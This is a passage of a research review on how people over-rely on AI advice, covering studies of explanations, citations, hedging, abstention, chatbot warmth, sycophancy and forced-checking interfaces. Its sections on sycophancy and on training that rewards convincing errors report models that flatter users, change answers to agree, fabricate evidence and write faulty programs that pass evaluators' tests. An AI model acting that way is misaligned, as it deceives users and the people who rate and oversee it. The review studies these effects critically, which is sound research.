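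People working alone were right on 82% of the beer reviews. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89%, and people who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and law-school questions when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Highlights chosen by a researcher worked no better than the AI's own.

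The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and learned to discount its advice. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

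### When checking is easier than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues reply that these explanations took too much effort to check. Someone who has to read a passage and then follow an argument about it may as well answer the question alone. In their cost-benefit model, people choose between accepting the AI's answer, solving the problem themselves and checking the explanation, based on how much effort each option takes and how likely it is to bring a benefit.

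Suppose a correct answer is worth ten minutes of effort to someone, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer unchecked is then worth eight minutes on average. Solving the problem alone is worth ten minutes minus the solving time. Checking the AI's explanation is worth, on average, ten minutes minus the checking time and a fifth of the solving time, because the person still has to solve the problem when the AI is wrong. The table applies this to mazes, with invented times.

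| Maze and explanation | Accept | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze (0.5 minutes to solve), path drawn in (0.3 to check) | 8 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Large maze (4 minutes to solve), path drawn in (0.5 to check) | 8 | 6 | 8.7 |
| Large maze (4 minutes to solve), written directions (3 to check) | 8 | 6 | 6.2 |

In the small maze, people would find the right answer with or without an explanation. In the large one, they would accept the AI's answer unless they could check it quickly. If the stakes were higher and a correct answer were worth 50 minutes, accepting the AI's answer would be worth 40 minutes and solving the maze 46, so people would solve even the large maze themselves.

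The experiments, with 731 participants, fit this pattern. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, after seeing a suggestion from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Showing the AI's path drawn on the maze had no detectable effect on overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but in large ones it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Written directions ("left, left, up") did no better than no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In another experiment, participants could earn 100 credits using only the AI's suggestion or accept fewer credits to see an explanation too. They gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written directions.

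However, whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path would find the error. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain no flaw that is this easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues give a good account of when people will bother to check an explanation, but checking helps only if the error can be found in the explanation.

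### What an explanation has to prove

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations lead to synergy between people and AI only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. An explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, a path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way, because anyone can see whether the path is open.

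If people can verify answers perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 50% of the time working with an AI that is right 10% of the time. This person would accept the AI's answer whenever it is correct and otherwise work alone, and so would be right 55% of the time (10% plus half of the remaining 90%).

Most explanations don't offer this kind of proof. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that both highlight text. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, readers can confirm the answer from the highlight. If it judges a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the answer seems plausible but may be wrong, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible. A bad explanation can also lead people to reject a correct answer.

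Checking an explanation may also fail to show whether the answer is right. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a valid path to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where they did, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had been enough without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known, and how far an explanation allows verification is a matter of judgement.

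### A medical diagnosis

A diagnosis is harder to verify than a path through a maze. A radiologist can see whether a scan shows the shadow an AI describes, but that shadow may fit several diseases. Checking the AI's reasoning may also take as long as reading the scan. Under both accounts, explanations should therefore help less with diagnoses than with mazes.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats.

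| What radiologists saw | Gain over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons | 2.5 points | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

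Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation.

Part of the gain arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, seeing the reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these cases with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with little or no explanation. However, this comparison leaves out the cases where the format might matter most. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured the reasoning.

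Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors, which is another reason to doubt that they used the reasoning to verify the diagnosis. They may have confirmed those diagnoses from the images instead. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists, including those who saw explanations.

The ranked list did worst, although doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people assume a list of five diagnoses is complete, so they stop looking for a disease that isn't on it. If so, a longer explanation can encourage errors of omission.

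### A citation in a court file

Checking whether a cited case exists is easy, but checking whether it supports a lawyer's argument requires reading the case and understanding the law. Citations are most useful for simple facts in long documents, because the reader can quickly confirm a fact that would have taken a long time to find.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI assistant for people who review requests for default judgment. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but it must first check the plaintiff's papers. In debt cases in Los Angeles, these papers average about 55 pages, and court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented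 it.

The assistant gives a recommendation on each legal requirement and links it to quotations or tables highlighted in the original papers. The software searches the papers for every quotation and discards any it cannot find, which prevents the assistant from citing an invented passage.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The assistant raised average accuracy on a requirement by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%, and cut the time spent by 25.9%. The benefit was clearest for facts that students would otherwise have had to search for. Errors fell by 62% on the balance of the debt and by 47% on the date of the last payment. The gains in speed and accuracy were not statistically significant for tracing who had owned the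 debt, which takes more reasoning.

Students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points. The difference could be due to chance, but it is weak evidence of synergy on a realistic task.

No group saw the recommendations without the citations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the citations contributed. The assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, so the students who used it might have improved just by following it. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. A quotation can prove that a document contains a date, but not that no other page contradicts it. Students with the assistant found 12 of the 19 defects in debtors' addresses, and students without it found 13. Accuracy on this requirement still improved, because students with the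 assistant wrongly rejected fewer valid cases.

### Sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots now often give sources too, but their readers are usually less thorough than trained reviewers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. They varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

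Participants opened the sources only 22 to 28% of the time, so it is not obvious why the sources helped. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, suggest that people may have responded more to the sources' reputation than to their content. People commonly make little use of sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users clicked on about 12% of references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates among the systems tested. Users were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

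People open sources more often when doing so takes less effort. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, participants could click to reveal two evidence documents on the same screen, and 64% opened both for every claim. They could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. They distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, using 73.4% of the right ones but still 35.7% of the wrong ones.

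Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty about it.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, but they made people less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because a summary seemed to be enough. Warren and colleagues credit the evidence with helping people judge the verdicts, but every group had access to it, so the experiment could not measure its effect.

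Studies that tested more precise links between claims and evidence had mixed results. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let users see the steps behind a chatbot's claims about data. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that links claims about research papers to supporting evidence. The tool lowered people's trust in the language model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it, possibly because some participants had little time to edit the answers.

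Sources also help only if they support the answer. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined more than 760,000 citations from ten models that search the web and found that 30.6% distorted their source. Readers may notice the distortion if they open the source, but they will miss it if the link alone reassures them.

### When the reader cannot judge the source either

All these aids require some knowledge of the subject. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into how one member of a group convinces the others of a correct answer. The others don't need to be able to solve the problem, but they must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Anyone who knows that a path can't cross a wall can check the solution to a maze, but the Swiss patient with double vision could not check his diagnosis this way. Even if he had read in a genuine medical source that visual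 disturbances can follow a catheter procedure, he might not have learned that ChatGPT had left out stroke.

Even specialists can mistake a wrong answer for a well-supported one. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether the sources that the AI cited supported its answer. When the AI was wrong and the physicians had initially been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they judged that at least one did. The researchers didn't control which sources seemed convincing, so physicians who already believed the AI may have been more inclined to see support.

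The physicians' impressions of the sources still gave some indication of whether the AI was right. It was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the sources saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But relying on apparent support to choose between the AI's answer and their own would have helped physicians little. In the cases where only one of the two was right at first, suppose physicians had accepted the AI's answer whenever a source seemed to support it and kept their own otherwise. They would have got only five more answers right than they actually did, and 25 fewer than if they had accepted every AI answer, because the AI was right in 50 of the 75 cases where no source seemed to support it.

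Readers with less knowledge have to use less reliable signs of credibility. When Warren and colleagues hid the names of the evidence sources, some participants looked for statistics instead and treated them as a sign that the evidence was credible. This is risky because anyone can put numbers in a misleading document.

Contradictions are a better sign of a wrong answer because a reader can often spot them without knowing the subject. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. A second AI could look for errors that the reader would miss, but if the two systems disagree, the reader still has to decide which one to believe.

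## How does the way a model answers change reliance?

Readers decide how much to rely on an answer partly by how sure it sounds, how long and friendly it is, and whether it agrees with them. Developers control all of these through training and instructions, so they can make people rely on a model more or less without changing how often it is right.

### Confidence that does not reach the reader

A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, and researchers can see the probability of the one it selects. This internal confidence is a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but chatbots don't normally show it.

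Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well users can infer a model's internal confidence from its explanations. They recorded the internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o on exam or trivia questions, and had each model explain its answers. Participants read the explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

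For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct one 75 to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the correct one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the exam questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This is partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50 to 63% right, so anyone used to better performance had reason to guess higher.

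In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident in an answer than explanations of 24 to 34 words, which made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help participants tell correct answers from wrong ones. They ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement.

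Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated correct from wrong answers. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, not a test of a chatbot designed to match its wording to its confidence. It still suggests that developers could fix part of the problem by having the model express its internal confidence in words.

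However, better estimates did not lead to better decisions. Participants also gave their own answers to the exam questions, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. When participants departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who are warned that an answer is doubtful but don't know the subject have nothing better to replace it with. The warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

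Models have become far more accurate since these experiments, but a more accurate model can still state its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues say current models cannot express uncertainty reliably.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot could show its confidence as a number. According to research reviewed in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), numbers are precise, but even experts often misread them, and people tend to find words more intuitive.

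How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be noise, but the difference between 4% and 96% is too large to be.

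More detailed warnings are not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens (words or parts of words) agreed with the AI more and were more confident in their own answers than people who saw it marked on whole relations between things. Confidence did not track correctness better with one format than with the other.

Kim and colleagues tested hedging phrases on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had adapted these from real Copilot answers. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a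 hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedging | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedging | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedging | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedging improved overall accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedging improved it less, and that improvement could be due to chance. Neither kind of hedging came close to undoing the harm from the wrong answers. One reason is that people given an AI answer mostly did not look elsewhere. They reported searching the internet for about 19% of the questions when the AI did not hedge, compared with 93% among people without AI.

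First-person hedging also made people less willing to use the system in future, lowering the average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. That would help users if the AI were wrong half the time, but would harm those who gave up on a good one.

### What hedging costs

Hedges lowered accuracy when the AI was right, though the group averages do not show this. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, a hedge lowered accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was right (from 94.8% to 83.1%) and raised it by about 15 when the AI was wrong (from 32.8% to 48.0%). This group's overall accuracy on the AI's correct answers was no lower than that of the group that never saw a hedge, because its members accepted the unhedged correct answers more readily. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by about 4 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when it was wrong.

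Hedging helped in this experiment because the AI was wrong so often. Suppose people respond the same way to impersonal hedges from an AI that is right on 850 of 1,000 questions.

| What the AI hedges | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 102 | 22.5 | −79.5 |
| 60% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones | 30.6 | 13.5 | −17.1 |
| 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones | 10.2 | 13.5 | +3.3 |

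An AI that hedges every answer reduces overreliance the most but also does the most harm overall. Hedging helps here only if it is at least four and a half times as common on wrong answers as on correct ones, or about 15 times as common if the AI is right 95% of the time. The ratio has to be this high because most of the answers people doubt from an accurate AI are correct, whether the doubt comes from the AI's hedging or their own suspicions.

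This calculation may understate the value of hedging. People would probably take hedges more seriously if hedges were usually justified, but participants didn't learn during the experiment how often they were. A hedge can also lead people to check an answer instead of rejecting it. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. If the search settles the question, a needless hedge wastes a few minutes but doesn't make someone reject a correct answer. When a wrong answer would do far more harm than needless doubt, as with a reassurance about stroke symptoms, hedging may be worthwhile even if it is often unnecessary.

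### Declining to answer

A model can withhold a doubtful answer instead of hedging it. This is called abstention, and it leaves the user with fewer answers to judge. In the earlier example, the AI was right 85% of the time and the user 60%. Suppose the AI declined to answer 60% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right. Without spotting any errors, a user would score 87% by accepting every answer the AI gave and answering the remaining questions with their usual 60% accuracy.

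That assumes people respond to the remaining advice as before. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two equally good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they had been right.

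One group got advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. For this group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, the AI advised participants in both groups to choose a good option they had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

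| | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financial experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who rated themselves as experts accepted more advice after the AI had abstained. The others accepted less, though that drop could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. Unlike self-rated expertise, people's actual accuracy before seeing advice did not predict how they responded to abstention.

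Abstention seems to have kept the experts paying attention to the advice. Among experts whose first choice was poor, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those who experienced abstention, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental burden. People with firm opinions have to reconcile them with each new recommendation, which is tiring, as it was for the radiologists who stopped using AI results they could not reconcile with their own. Fewer recommendations reduce this work. Less confident people find the decision itself hard, so receiving less advice does not ease the burden. Consistent with this explanation, experts rated the burden at 2.64 out of 5 with constant advice and 2.14 when the AI sometimes abstained, while the others rated it at 2.81 in both cases.

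The researchers attribute the difference to burden, but they estimate that lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15.1-point rise in acceptance among experts. Their statistical model also assumed that any other effect of abstention was the same for experts and non-experts, so it could not detect another reason for the experts' response. One possible reason is that the group with constant advice was twice recommended the alternative good option when the other group received no recommendation, which may have seemed pointless to someone who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that this kind of disagreement discouraged experts, but the study had so few experts that they could easily have missed it.

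The AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, so accepting more of it could do no harm, and doing so seems to have made the experts' final choices more accurate. If the AI were sometimes wrong, the same willingness to listen could also lead them to accept more wrong answers. The experiment could not test whether they could tell the good advice from the bad.

### Warmth

A chatbot's friendliness doesn't indicate whether its answers are right. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether friendliness affects reliance by having 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three of them. The chatbot's answers had the same content for everyone, but half the participants saw a warm version, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or use other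 chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier models got wrong, but current models could answer most of them correctly, so they wrote five of the six questions themselves.

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked an answer. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected its answer more often, whether it was right or wrong.

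When the chatbot was wrong, people who saw the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it as people who saw the neutral version. Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would agree with the warm one about 67% of the time. Warmth had nearly the same effect on agreement with correct answers (1.9 times the odds), though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper presents the finding as an effect on overreliance, but the simplest reading is that a friendly tone makes people somewhat more willing to accept whatever they are told. Warmth did not significantly lower accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because some people would otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

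### Arguments, questions and distractions

A chatbot can also present the same evidence in different ways. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 factual claims and let them ask for advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, using one of eight styles to present a passage that settled the claim. For the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, for example, the plain advice would be that he co-founded Nike, while the Socratic advice was a question about how Nike and ASICS were connected.

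Plain statements and step-by-step deductions improved accuracy the most, with the deductions raising it by about 22 percentage points. Socratic questions did not improve accuracy, although people spent 18 seconds longer on claims with these questions than on claims with plain statements. Advice containing deliberate absurdities, such as describing noble gases as generous members of high society, raised accuracy by about 18 points, perhaps because people could tell the facts from the jokes. Participants most liked advice that surrounded the facts with distracting context, but it had no reliable effect on accuracy.

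People became more confident after every style of advice, including the styles that did not help. In the experiments on long explanations, more text also raised confidence without improving judgement. The ranking of the styles is less certain because each style came with its own five claims, and some claims may have been easier to settle with a hint. Sabouri and colleagues also call the study exploratory.

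### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is harmful because it makes a model's agreement less informative. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and tells an 85% accurate model what they think. If the model answers independently and agrees, the chance that the user is right rises to 89%. If the model instead gives in half the time when it would have disagreed, its agreement raises the chance to only 71%. When the model does disagree, the user is right 21% of the time in either case, so a sycophantic model's disagreement is just as good a warning, but it comes half as often.

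Users cannot see how often a model changes its answers to agree with them, so they are likely to treat its agreement as independent support. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which agreeable answers reinforce what users already believe and discourage them from examining it. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people failed to check search results that confirmed their beliefs. Even honest agreement can lead people to keep a wrong answer, as the confident quiz teams usually did when one AI shared theirs.

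This evidence is indirect because none of it compares a sycophantic model with an independent one. The measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would also tend to miss the problem, because they exclude cases where the person and the model initially agree.

A model can also seem agreeable while arguing against the user. In the conversations collected by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers flattered people and acknowledged their position more often than human advisers did. Advisers acknowledged the other person's position more when arguing for a false answer, and used more mathematics and general principles when arguing for a true one. They made true but misleading statements without also making a false one in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, so a listener who checked individual statements would usually have had a plain error to find.

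### Training that rewards convincing errors

Developers can end up with a persuasive or flattering model without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that look right, the chatbot learns to produce them, and on questions the raters cannot judge, a convincing wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one.

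Raters' preferences make this worse. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate one with hedges, so training teaches models to assert things whether or not they have grounds for them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or long.

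Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' output before and after the training. In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

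| | Questions, ratings of arguments | Questions, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their output more often. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They worked as hard as before, using their full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained models' programs. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the evaluators' own tests.

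The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers trained the model to pass simple tests. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in a set, reasoning that their evaluators mostly used simple tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and reported a more serious problem: major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The percentages in the table are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training increases overreliance. The reviewers do not dispute that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

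*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports that point in a more extreme setting. It trained models with a reward that depended only on how far they changed a listener's beliefs. Misaligned tactics, including fabrication, became substantially more common because the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest means. Few developers would train a general chatbot this way, so the result is better evidence that rewarding persuasion encourages these tactics than of how strongly it usually does so. The paper also found that telling the models which strategies to use, starting from a stronger model and building honesty into the reward made them both better behaved and more persuasive.

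### What developers say they want

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. The 2025 version, which the company has since reorganised, ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, hedging makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer better. But the ranking does not set how many needless hedges are worth one justified warning, which depends on the model's accuracy and how much harm an error would do.

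In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic instead asks that a model be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, the user would still have to decide when a doubt is worth acting on. Calibration also does not guarantee that a model's confidence will be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 85% of the time and labels every answer "85% sure" is calibrated, but the label does not help its user tell which answers are wrong.

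The 2025 Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both tell models not to be sycophantic. The Model Spec mainly addressed emotional reliance and told models to support users' ties to other people. The constitution also covers practical reliance, and its test is whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Someone who just wants a working program may be happy to rely on Claude for it, while someone who wants to learn programming may not be. This is a sensible test of dependence, but it does not show whether to believe a particular answer, because the Swiss patient who stayed at home would have endorsed his reliance on ChatGPT until his third episode.

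## Do forced checks, training and mandatory human review work?

Forcing people to think before they accept an AI's answer makes them follow fewer wrong answers. It often seems to make them follow fewer correct ones too, so in most experiments their overall accuracy hardly changes. The evidence for warnings and training is weaker. Laws that put a person in charge of an AI's decisions don't enable that person to tell which decisions are wrong.

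### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface or procedure that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors' snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on AI advice with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

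Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button.
- Update: they answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: they saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion.

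| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced checks more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people who had them still did much worse than people without AI. The three designs for forced checks did not differ significantly.

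Overall accuracy rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong would by itself have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right. Calculating roughly from the averages, it fell from about 72% to about 67% on those meals. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy by two or three points.

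Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 for plain explanations). On average, they did not like or trust these designs significantly less, but the people who liked and trusted the system least tended to do best when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between designs that work and designs that people accept. Some people may also have liked the system less because they noticed more of the AI's errors.

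Forced checks may have helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forced checks raised the rate of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking hard and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the second increase could be due to chance. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence that forced checks mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard is mixed.

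### Forced checks in later experiments

Later experiments have found smaller benefits. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two hard law-school reasoning questions and estimate the contents of jars in two pictures. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported.

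On both tasks, people in this group were better at keeping their own answer when the advice was bad. They also followed good advice somewhat less often on the reasoning questions, though that difference could be chance. By one measure, they ignored more good advice on the jar task. They took significantly longer and were no more accurate overall.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from letting people choose when to see advice. In the experiment, 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When advice was available on request, participants asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw advice, but they did worse on pairs the AI got right and perhaps slightly better on pairs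 it got wrong. They were more inclined to follow advice they had asked for.

The questions used in a forced check also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth had no forced questions.

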